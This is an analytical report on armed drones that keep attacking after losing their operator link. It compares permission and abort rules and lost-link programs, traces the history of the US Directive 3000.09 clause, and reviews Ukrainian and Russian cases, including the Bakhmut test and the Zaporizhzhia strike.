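# Weapons that strike after losing their link, and the operators who might have refused

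## How an operator controls an uncrewed weapon, and what happens when the link fails

An uncrewed weapon is an armed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody on board. For most of those now in use, an operator elsewhere steers the weapon and decides when to strike. A data connection called the link carries the picture from the weapon's camera to the operator and the operator's commands back to the weapon. These weapons have quickly become common in war. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

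Because links can fail, an uncrewed weapon needs a lost-link behaviour, a preset response for when commands stop arriving. A drone may fly home, circle, or come down. Some weapons complete the attack without an operator, a design called fallback autonomy. Militaries want it because an enemy could otherwise defeat the weapon by jamming its radio. But it also means that a strike can go ahead even if the operator watching the target would have called it off.

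### One mission, from order to impact

A small one-way attack drone carries a camera, a radio and an explosive charge, and ends its flight by hitting the target. Its pilot flies it by watching video from its nose. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike of this kind. Each drone has a pilot, and the team also has an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the charge, and a commander who decides whether to attack. For example, their headquarters might want them to destroy a truck that a reconnaissance drone has spotted beside a farmhouse.

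The order first reaches the commander, who can object to it or delay it instead of passing it to the crew. Any crew member can also object. Someone then programs the drone with its route, the limits of its area and what to do if it loses its link, unless the manufacturer has already fixed that last setting. The engineer fits the charge. The programmer and the engineer could each decline, openly or by deliberately doing the job badly. The pilot could do the same at launch, or falsely report a flat battery. All of these count as refusal, which is a person's deliberate decision not to carry out an order to use force, whether they announce it or disguise it as error or delay.

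Before launch, the crew can refuse without using the link. Once the drone is in the air, refusing requires the link, and some of the crew can no longer intervene at all. The engineer, for example, can no longer control the charge.

The pilot and the sensor operator now search for the truck. If they don't want to find it, they can search the wrong field and report that they found nothing. When a truck appears, one of them selects it as the target, perhaps by marking it on the screen. Software may help with this, since automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, but in this mission a person still has to accept any target the software identifies. The commander then gives or withholds permission to attack.

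The crew gets its best view of the target during the final approach, which lasts only seconds. A truck seen from two kilometres away may turn out to have children sitting in its shade. The pilot can still pull away before impact, even if the commander has already approved the strike.

Late refusal is refusal after launch by someone who can see the target at that time. In this mission the pilot, the sensor operator and a commander watching the video can all refuse in this way, but they need the link to do so.

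Many older weapons, such as artillery shells, never gave operators a chance to refuse after firing. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, makes this point about missiles in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He describes a near-future air-to-air missile used where there are no communications. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its seeker then looks for a target, with no way for anyone to overrule it. Horowitz argues that talk of a human "in the loop" wrongly implies a continuous oversight that many existing weapons lack. That is a fair correction, but late refusal did become widely available once remote operation let a person watch the target during the weapon's flight. Fallback autonomy therefore matters for refusal mainly where it replaces remote operation, and much less where it replaces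 a shell.

### Why links fail

Over the link, the drone sends its crew video, its position, its battery level and warnings, and the crew sends back steering commands, target marks and orders to strike or break off. Either direction can fail while the other still works. A pilot may see clear video from a drone that no longer responds, or still control a drone while seeing only static.

A defender can break the link deliberately by jamming it, which means transmitting noise on the frequencies the drone's receiver uses. Whether a command gets through depends on how strong it is relative to the noise when both reach the drone. Radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer beside the target is one kilometre from it, the noise arrives a hundred times stronger than the command. The operator's disadvantage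 grows as the drone approaches the target. Directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies improve the odds, but the defender still has the advantage of being closer to the drone.

Hills, buildings and, over longer ranges, the curvature of the Earth also block radio signals. A drone diving at something on the ground tends to drop out of sight of the operator's antenna just as it arrives, so the link is often weakest in the last seconds, when the crew can see most. Larger aircraft avoid part of this problem by relaying their signals through satellites, but this adds a delay and more equipment that can fail. Ordinary faults can also break the link, such as a broken antenna, a software crash or a power cut at the ground station, or an enemy may find and kill the crew.

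The simplest onboard software cannot distinguish between these causes. It runs a timer and starts the lost-link behaviour when no valid message has arrived for a set number of seconds. A crew that deliberately stops sending messages, or switches off its transmitter because it does not want to go through with the attack, triggers the same behaviour as a jammer.

### What a weapon does without its link

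According to CSIS, most of today's drones fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose their link to the operator. More capable ones follow one of a small number of programs.

| Behaviour | What the weapon does | What becomes of the decision to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies a stored route back to its launch point or another safe place | The attack lapses until a person orders it again |
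| Loiter | Circles or holds position, waiting for the link to come back | The operator decides, if contact resumes in time |
| Land or crash | Comes down at once or at a chosen spot, sometimes after disarming its charge | The attack lapses |
| Continue, with target-lock fallback | Finishes the attack on a target that a person had already selected | The earlier human choice stands and nobody can revise it |
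| Continue, with target-search fallback | Finds and attacks something that fits a programmed description or area | No person has chosen the particular thing it hits |

Designers often combine these options. A drone might circle for five minutes, then head home, then ditch if its fuel runs low. Each option has practical drawbacks. Returning requires navigation, and a jammer that blocks the link may well block satellite positioning too. Returning is also a poor choice for many one-way drones because it brings a live warhead back to the people who launched it. Loitering uses fuel and exposes a slow aircraft to enemy fire. These drawbacks make continuing attractive from a purely military point of view.

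The two kinds of fallback in the last rows differ in whether a person or the software selects the target. With target-lock fallback, a person has already picked out the truck, and the onboard software keeps it centred in the camera picture and steers towards it. A drone that flies on to coordinates its crew entered before launch also belongs in this category, since a person chose the spot. With target-search fallback, the crew describe a target, such as a type of vehicle within a certain area, and the software selects which vehicle to attack.

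The timing of the failure matters as much as the type. A drone that loses contact one second before impact will probably hit the truck whatever its program, because its momentum leaves it no time to turn away. If it loses contact twenty minutes before impact, the scene in the farmhouse yard may have changed considerably by the time it arrives.

### Remotely operated, semi-autonomous, autonomous

None of these behaviours neatly fits the term "autonomous weapon", which people use loosely. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observed that no one can agree on what it means, and international talks have no agreed definition either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress. The American definitions are the most detailed starting point, and they depend on what the operator does in choosing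 and attacking targets, and hardly at all on technical sophistication.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the US military, defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time the shot and home in by itself. A particular formation of enemy tanks would count as a specific group, but a model of tank would not. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack.

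Under these definitions, target-lock fallback is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target, and target-search fallback is autonomous. The same drone can be remotely operated until the link fails and autonomous afterwards. The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by capability, so one with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes generally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. A weapon with only semi-autonomous modes does not need that extra review. A drone that strikes a truck its pilot had marked therefore gets much less scrutiny than one that searches for trucks itself, although the pilot cannot redirect either one after the link fails.

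American policy also does not guarantee that a person can make a late decision about an attack. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. If a weapon cannot complete an attack as its commanders and operators intended, the department requires it to end the attack or get further input from an operator.

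*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), starts from nearly the same definition as the American directive, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but puts more emphasis on how the strike is triggered. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. This definition includes landmines, which the American directive leaves out. But the ICRC also holds that "locking on" to a target someone has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Target-lock fallback therefore falls outside both definitions, and anyone worried about late refusal cannot rely on the word "autonomous"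 to identify the weapons that raise that concern.

The American directive may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it and called for a review every year after that. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones, as well as the drones themselves, because it expects the decision to strike to be made increasingly in that software.

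### Authority given in advance

Predelegation is authority to use force that a leader grants in advance, in case nobody can reach the people who would normally decide. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. A surprise attack might kill the president or cut communications with the armed forces, and an enemy who expected that to prevent retaliation would have a reason to attack. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower therefore approved instructions that let certain senior American commanders use nuclear weapons in such an emergency. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who are to open them if an attack has destroyed the government. Fallback autonomy is similar in that a person grants the authority beforehand and it takes effect when contact is lost. But a military commander can still decline to use that authority when the moment comes,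 whereas nobody is in a position to refuse when a drone runs its lost-link program. As Horowitz notes, the 2022 nuclear policy of the United States keeps a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons, but no such requirement covers conventional weapons.

An operator with a working link can look at a target and decide, at the last moment, not to strike it. With fallback autonomy, the operator loses that choice whenever the link fails. A ruler who fears that soldiers will refuse to strike, perhaps because the targets are the ruler's own people, might therefore want weapons with fallback autonomy.

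## What a weapon's default does to a human veto

An operator has a veto over a strike if their decision not to strike is enough to prevent it. While the link works, the operator can use that veto by sending a command or, in some designs, by not sending one. Once the link fails, commands no longer reach the weapon, so whether the operator still has a veto depends on what the designers programmed the weapon to do without them.

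In the earlier example of the truck beside the farmhouse, a drone is flying towards the truck, which the pilot has marked as the target. The link drops with ninety seconds of flight left, and the last picture before that shows nobody inside. Half a minute later, a family comes out of the farmhouse and gets into the truck. The pilot would call off the attack if they knew, but usually they would not know, because the picture disappears along with the controls. If only the command channel has failed, the pilot sees the family get in but cannot send the drone a command.

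### Permission rules and abort rules

Under a permission rule, the weapon may strike only after a person sends a command. Under an abort rule, it strikes unless a person sends a command to stop. Both give the pilot a veto while the link works, so a manufacturer could truthfully say of either that a person can prevent the strike. But using the veto takes more effort under an abort rule. The pilot can spare the truck under a permission rule by doing nothing, but under an abort rule the pilot has to notice the family, decide to stop and press the button in time, and the command has to get through. A pilot who is distracted, slow or in doubt will therefore kill the family under an abort rule but not under a permission rule.

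The abort rule also makes refusal harder to disguise. When a strike needs the pilot's permission, the pilot can refuse by hesitating until the moment has passed, then blame a blurry picture. Under the abort rule, refusing requires sending a command, which the control software can log with a time and a name. The pilot may still have a good excuse.

The usual labels are not enough to determine which rule a weapon follows. The Congressional Research Service describes weapons that an operator can monitor and halt as "human on the loop", which amounts to an abort rule. It describes semi-autonomous weapons as "human in the loop", but these could follow either an abort rule or a permission rule, because the American definition requires only that an operator has selected the target. It does not require a separate command to strike.

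### Four combinations

Designers can pair either rule with either response to a lost link. In the table below, "return" means any program that breaks off the attack, including landing or circling until contact resumes, and "continue" means completing the attack. The link drops after the pilot has marked the truck but before the pilot has sent a command to strike or to stop.

| Rule while the link works | Program when the link fails | What happens to the family | Has an operator who does nothing stopped the strike? |
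|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Return | They survive | Yes, both before and after the link fails |
| Permission | Continue | The drone hits the truck | Yes while the link works, no after it fails |
| Abort | Return | They survive | No while the link works, yes after it fails |
| Abort | Continue | The drone hits the truck | No, at any time |

A permission rule with a return program protects the family best. The drone strikes only on command and leaves if it loses its link, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone knowing the family is there.

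A permission rule with a continue program is the easiest combination to misunderstand. The pilot may be withholding the command to strike to see who uses the truck, but if the link fails, the software stops requiring that command. Someone told only that the drone needs human permission to strike would wrongly expect it to spare the truck.

In a milder version, the drone continues only if the pilot approved the strike before the link failed. The pilot can no longer withdraw that approval, so the family dies because of an approval the pilot gave for an empty truck. A return program prevents this only if it also cancels approvals the pilot has already given.

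With an abort rule and a return program, the family is safer if the link fails than if it works while the pilot is looking elsewhere. The link acts like a dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver lets go. If the abort button does not respond, the pilot could still save the family by switching off the transmitter.

Under an abort rule, the strike goes ahead unless the pilot calls it off. If the weapon is also programmed to continue after losing its link, the pilot can stop the strike only while the link works.

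Once the link has failed, the choice between a permission rule and an abort rule no longer affects the outcome. Under either rule, a weapon programmed to return spares the truck and one programmed to continue destroys it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that the conditions that make autonomy most useful, such as blocked communications, are also those in which "a human fail-safe is structurally absent". That is true of weapons that continue, but a weapon that returns does not strike, even though the human is just as absent.

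Programming a drone to return when it loses its link also prevents strikes that the operator wanted. If the truck carried rockets that a crew was about to fire at a town, the pilot would want the drone to finish its attack, but it would turn back. A designer who cannot know what the operator would have wanted has to choose between risking a strike the operator would have refused and preventing one the operator would have wanted.

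### A marked truck, any truck, and a shell

Under target-lock fallback, the drone continues its attack on the marked truck even after the family gets in, because the software checks only that the truck is the same one. If they drive off, the drone follows them. If the drone is instead flying to coordinates the crew entered, the family escapes by driving away, and the drone hits whatever is now at that spot.

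An article from the Council on Foreign Relations classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects its targets independently. This excludes loitering munitions, drones that wait in the air for a good moment to attack, if a person chose the target beforehand. The distinction is reasonable for identifying who chose the target, but it doesn't account for how long ago they chose it. A family is far more likely to get into a targeted truck within an hour than within five seconds.

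Under target-search fallback, the drone may hit the truck by the farmhouse or a similar one down the road that nobody in the crew has seen. The crew could have refused to enter the target description, but they had no chance to refuse an attack on that second truck in particular.

An artillery shell, which never had a link, would kill the family too. But the gun crew know that firing is their last decision, so they have a reason to wait for better information. A drone crew may launch on weaker evidence because they expect to take another look on the way. If the link then fails and the drone continues, it strikes on evidence that the crew thought was good enough to launch but not to strike. In that case, fallback autonomy could lead to a worse decision than using a shell would have. Crews could avoid this by treating every launch as final, but they would give up much of what makes a link useful.

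### Cutting the link on purpose

A simple lost-link timer responds the same way to a deliberate cut as to jamming, which matters if people on the same side disagree about a strike. Suppose the family gets into the truck while the link still works, and the pilot decides to abort. A superior who wants the strike to go ahead could have the link switched off before the pilot sends the abort command. A technician at a relay station or the company that runs the satellite connection could also cut it. If the drone is programmed to continue after losing its link, it will then hit the truck.

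Whoever cuts the link does not have to persuade or threaten the pilot, and does not need access to the drone. The pilot may not realise the cut was deliberate, since it can look just like jamming. If the drone has a permission rule and a continue program, the superior does not even have to act before the pilot does, because cutting the link removes the need for the approval the pilot has withheld.

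If a weapon is programmed to return when it loses its link, cutting the link stops the strike. A superior who wants the strike therefore has to keep open a link that the pilot can use to abort. The crew can also stop the attack by switching off their own transmitter. If the weapon is programmed to strike after losing its link, switching off the transmitter instead helps whoever wants the strike, because the crew can no longer abort it.

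A deliberate cut works only after someone has launched the weapon. With target-lock fallback, someone must also have selected a target, so a pilot who never marks the truck leaves the drone with nothing to attack. Target-search fallback removes that protection. Whoever cuts the link can no longer see the target or correct the drone's aim, and a commander able to cut it could often find a more willing pilot instead. The danger described here is deduced from how lost-link timers work, not drawn from a known incident.

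An enemy can trigger the same program unintentionally. Jamming a drone to protect the truck may cut off the operator, who may be the only person who would have called off the strike.

### Permissions that shrink quickly and return slowly

In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed a more gradual alternative to having the weapon either return or continue. It uses what he calls a weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may take without fresh human input. Navigating, tracking a target and striking it would be separate permissions. Each would depend on evidence that the designers specify in advance, such as working sensors, a reliable position, a firm identification of the target and the status of the operator.

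Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." If a required piece of evidence fails, the weapon immediately loses every permission that depends on it. It regains a permission only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new input. Designers could combine these conditions to suit the mission.

The delay exists because a failing link often comes back briefly. Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its link and its satellite navigation while smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. The software correctly withdraws permission to strike. Then the link flickers back, or the camera gets a steady view of the target for a few seconds. If one good reading is enough to restore full permission, the weapon may strike on the basis of that brief reading. An enemy could influence when the weapon is free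 to attack by jamming in short bursts, which can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. Engineers solve a similar problem in thermostats by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so that it does not keep switching on and off around a single temperature.

Oktenli also wants each permission to lapse if the evidence behind it changes before the strike, for example because the weapon has lost the target and found it again. He would have testers attack the recovery step with intermittent interference to see whether they can make a weapon switch repeatedly between being allowed to strike and not. US test procedures already call for trials under electronic attack and in degraded conditions. He argues that testers should also record how a weapon's permissions change during those trials.

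Whether this would save the family depends on what the designers count as required evidence. If striking requires contact with an operator, the drone loses permission as soon as the link drops, so a superior who cut the link would prevent the strike instead of forcing it. If striking requires only a firm identification of the truck, the drone's camera can provide that while the family is climbing in. Letting permissions lapse when the scene changes might help, but only if the software treats people entering the truck as a relevant change. Oktenli expects a loitering munition near civilians to need different recovery conditions from a short-range defence against a mass attack.

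The obvious military objection is that if jamming removes a weapon's permission to strike, an enemy will jam continuously to create an area safe from attack. Oktenli replies that giving a weapon full permission on poor evidence does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He adds that a jammed weapon could still usefully navigate, track the target, relay data or move to a better position. It could also be allowed to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other types would require fresh confirmation from outside.

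This reply shrinks the sanctuary but does not remove it. If a drone may watch the truck but not hit it, the truck stays intact for as long as the jamming lasts, and a small drone's battery may run out first. Oktenli removes the sanctuary only for targets that stay open to attack, and he does so by allowing fallback autonomy. The important decision is then which targets should stay open to attack. A pickup truck of a kind that farmers also drive would be a poor candidate, even if all the sensors identify it as a pickup truck.

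### The American clause on lost communications

The US military once had an explicit rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, let semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary approval process. For those on board or integrated with uncrewed platforms, however, designers first had to ensure that if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised operator had already selected them.

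The clause ruled out target-search fallback for these weapons, so a drone that lost its link on the way to the farmhouse could not look for a different truck. But the clause allowed target-lock fallback. The drone could finish its attack on the truck the pilot had marked, even if the family had arrived, because the clause concerned only whether an operator had selected the target. It did not require a permission rule, a return program or any means of aborting.

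A weapon that failed the condition barring target-search fallback could still go ahead if it passed senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense could waive that review in cases of urgent military need. According to an article in Lawfare, people inside and outside the department have often misread the directive as banning certain weapons, when it only sets out which ones need extra review.

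The clause also left out many weapons:

- It did not cover autonomous weapons. One that had passed senior review could search for targets with or without a link.
- It did not cover semi-autonomous weapons on crewed platforms, such as a missile fired from a piloted jet. A one-way attack drone does seem to fit the directive's broad definition of an uncrewed platform, although the text does not mention such drones.
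- The directive as a whole excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided missiles.
- The directive binds only the Department of Defense. As Human Rights Watch pointed out in its review of the 2023 version, it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, or to law enforcement and border control.

The Department of Defense dropped the clause in 2023. Target-lock fallback still does not trigger senior review. Target-search fallback generally still does, because the new text requires review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, apart from a few exempt uses, mainly defensive ones (Scharre, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

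The drafters may have thought the new wording made the old clause redundant. Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the 2012 directive, did not include the dropped clause among the changes he considered most significant. Human Rights Watch criticised the removal of several references to "control" but did not mention this deletion. Jamming was part of the case for a new directive. A former official from the office that rewrote it argued in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

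Still, the 2012 clause specified what a weapon must not do when it loses contact, and the 2023 text has no equivalent. The closest is the general requirement that a weapon end its attack or get more input if it cannot stay within the limits its commander and operator intended. Scharre noted that the new version applies this to the area of an attack as well as its duration, which rules out weapons that could roam indefinitely. But losing the link does not in itself breach the requirement. If the commander intended the drone to finish its attack without contact, finishing it is consistent with that intention. The 2023 text lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, but adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

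The directive's definitions may be stricter about operator-supervised weapons, the autonomous weapons that a person can override. An operator must be able to stop such a weapon's attack even if the weapon fails, and the directive counts the effects of jamming as a possible failure. On a literal reading, a weapon that keeps attacking after jamming cuts off its operator is not operator-supervised. It would then lose the exemption from senior review that applies to some defensive operator-supervised weapons.

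It is unclear how much protection the review provides. In 2019 a department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Human Rights Watch. Waivers have also become easier to request. In 2012 the three reviewing officials had to request one together, but Scharre observed that since 2023 any one of them can do so alone. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

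The update to the directive that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the department has issued one. Gallego (2026), a letter from a US senator to the secretary of defense, asked how the department would limit the risks if a new version left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment over the use of force. Congress may also intervene. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate's draft defence bill contains detailed rules on autonomous weapons, while the House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but give the Pentagon more discretion over the contents.

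## Which weapons already continue without a link, and why

Ukraine already makes large-scale use of drones that can continue an attack after losing their link, almost always against a target that a person has marked. Russia has deployed similar drones. Weapons that search for their own targets without a link are much rarer. The best-documented recent examples were used in combat trials, one of which killed three civilians. Armies and manufacturers cite jamming and a shortage of soldiers as the main reasons for these designs.

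### How a small attack drone finishes its attack

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small one-way type in the farmhouse example. The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand, finds a target and places a marker over it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the target without the radio, so the drone can continue toward it if jamming cuts the signal.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* described one such attack from a video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The drone lost its signal several times early in the clip, while the pilot was still flying it. After 56 seconds, the display showed that the drone was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, it had locked on and the message had changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The drone then flew at the marked point without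 further input. The attack usually fails if the link is lost permanently before the pilot confirms a target.

The lock also helps when nobody is jamming. The Hornet, a larger strike drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, but the signal can vanish in a sharp turn or a steep dive, according to a Ukrainian drone analyst in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a news report based on a Business Insider article. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way*, an analysis of early Ukrainian footage, suggested that some FPV drones might just have been holding their last course after the link broke. That works against a parked tank, but to hit a moving one the drone has to track it.

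Tracking software may also do more than follow the pilot's marker. Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters in November 2025, interviewed a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, whose guidance system had been trained on images of cars, motorcycles and other targets. If Mex sets a marker two or three kilometres out, the system adjusts to the car by itself. This makes the weapon more accurate, but the pilot's choice can be less exact than the term "target lock" implies, because the software might lock onto the wrong car if two similar ones were close to the marker.

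### Ranges, hit rates and numbers

Ukrainian drones can now recognise targets from an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions, up from about 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. The TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for only the last 400 to 500 metres, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing Le Monde.

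These distances determine how long a drone might fly with nobody able to call it off. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72 seconds. In the earlier example, 18 seconds might be just enough for a family to come out of the farmhouse and reach the truck, and 72 seconds would be plenty. A longer lock range makes the drone harder to jam, but also lengthens the time in which a pilot may be unable to stop it.

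The military benefit is large. CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, so a unit can often achieve its aim with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. In its first test, the TFL-1 hit with all of its first ten launches, but that is too few to show that it beats the CSIS range, because a drone with a true hit rate of 75 percent would do the same about one time in eighteen.

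Soldiers have been less impressed than those figures might suggest. One operator told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit near Kharkiv, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles. His operators therefore double-check its target locks, which they can do only while they have the drone's video feed.

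In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a tiny part of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Pavlov and Hunder reported that by late 2025 it had introduced dozens of these guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones. *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* (Litnarovych) reported that The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy had started mass production of an FPV drone with the guidance built in. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dated large-scale use to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for larger "middle-strike" drones. Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, but there is no public count of how many can finish an attack alone.

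Middle-strike drones fly 30 to 200 kilometres and cost thousands of dollars each. Analysts counted 130 strikes by these drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

### Who picks the target on longer flights

The Ukrainian analyst in 24 Канал's report said that an operator still chooses the Hornet's target and that the software only recognises it, follows it and steers. On that account, the Hornet has target-lock fallback. By contrast, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that an operator flies its middle-strike drones to a designated square on the map, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). The software looks for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a valid target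 by itself and steers the final dive.

If no one has to approve that marker, these drones search for targets whether or not their link has failed. But the ministry's description may omit a step in which the operator accepts the target. That would fit Ukraine's official position, reported by Pavlov and Hunder, that a human must make any decision to strike. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) says another drone, the Bumblebee, can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. It also doesn't specify whether a pilot has to choose the target first.

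In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and hit targets that people had specified in advance. This was target-lock fallback, although the planners had chosen the targets long before a pilot could have looked at a particular aircraft through the drone's camera.

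### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported a test from about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without a person approving the targets. Another Small Wars Journal article described them as quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

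This was target search. The drones dropped the link themselves rather than losing it to jamming, but the result was the same as with target-search fallback.

The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed it. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building an autonomous system for intercepting drones, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He said of the weapon, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" (quoted in Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*).

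Tom's Hardware reported that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, though officials said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. The test was apparently never repeated. The ban could explain this just as well as one academic's conclusion that the test must have shown humans to be militarily useful.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. In the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that, according to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, the Russian crew had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once there, it was to choose its exact target by itself, most likely a propane tank,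 using software trained to recognise such tanks.

The drone had a camera but no antenna for contacting an operator. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation. It therefore belongs with weapons that never had a link, and it did not have fallback autonomy because it had no connection to lose. It chose its target through a narrow form of target search, since people had already picked the petrol station.

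Whether the design removed a chance to refuse the strike after launch depends on what Russia would otherwise have launched. As Kramer explained, earlier drones either had a pilot or flew to programmed coordinates. A pilot might have seen Bubynets running and turned away, but a drone flying to coordinates would not have given anyone that chance either. The decision to attack a civilian petrol station also came before launch, when whoever programmed the route could have refused.

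Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine has been testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. As of August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

### Loitering munitions and their abort functions

Loitering munitions had some of these features well before the war in Ukraine. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 models that at least 16 countries had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of them as keeping a human in the loop. The operator must authorise a strike, watches the weapon through a two-way link and can use an "abort/wave-off" function if conditions change.

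An abort function adds a chance to withdraw permission to a rule that requires it, but buyers can't tell from an advertised abort function what the weapon does when its link fails. The War Zone reports, for example, that the American Switchblade's autopilot takes over for the final attack, partly because terrain can block the operator's signal. Bode and Watts also warned that public information is too limited to establish how much control operators really have.

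The main exception in their study is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks air defences by homing in on radar signals. Once someone has activated it, it can find and strike a radar without a link or further human intervention, so it belongs with target-search weapons. It is unclear whether any army has used it in that way. Few things other than a military radar transmit like one, while searching for trucks or people with a camera leaves much more room for error.

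The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, is a disputed case. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's Tripoli government had used it against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drone could attack without a data connection to its operator. STM, the manufacturer, said that an operator has to select the target and approve the attack. The panel did not publish evidence of which mode the drones were using, or clearly state that one had killed anybody while operating alone.

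The Kargu-2 was a target-search weapon in Libya if the panel was right, but an ordinary remotely operated weapon with unknown lost-link behaviour if STM was right. The case is therefore weak evidence that attacks without a link happened in 2020. The reports from Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia are more detailed.

### Fibre-optic drones as a test of motive

An army can defeat jamming and still keep the operator by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds during flight. Radio jammers cannot interrupt the cable, so the pilot keeps video and control until impact. Commanders who mainly wanted to stop pilots from refusing would have little reason to buy such a drone.

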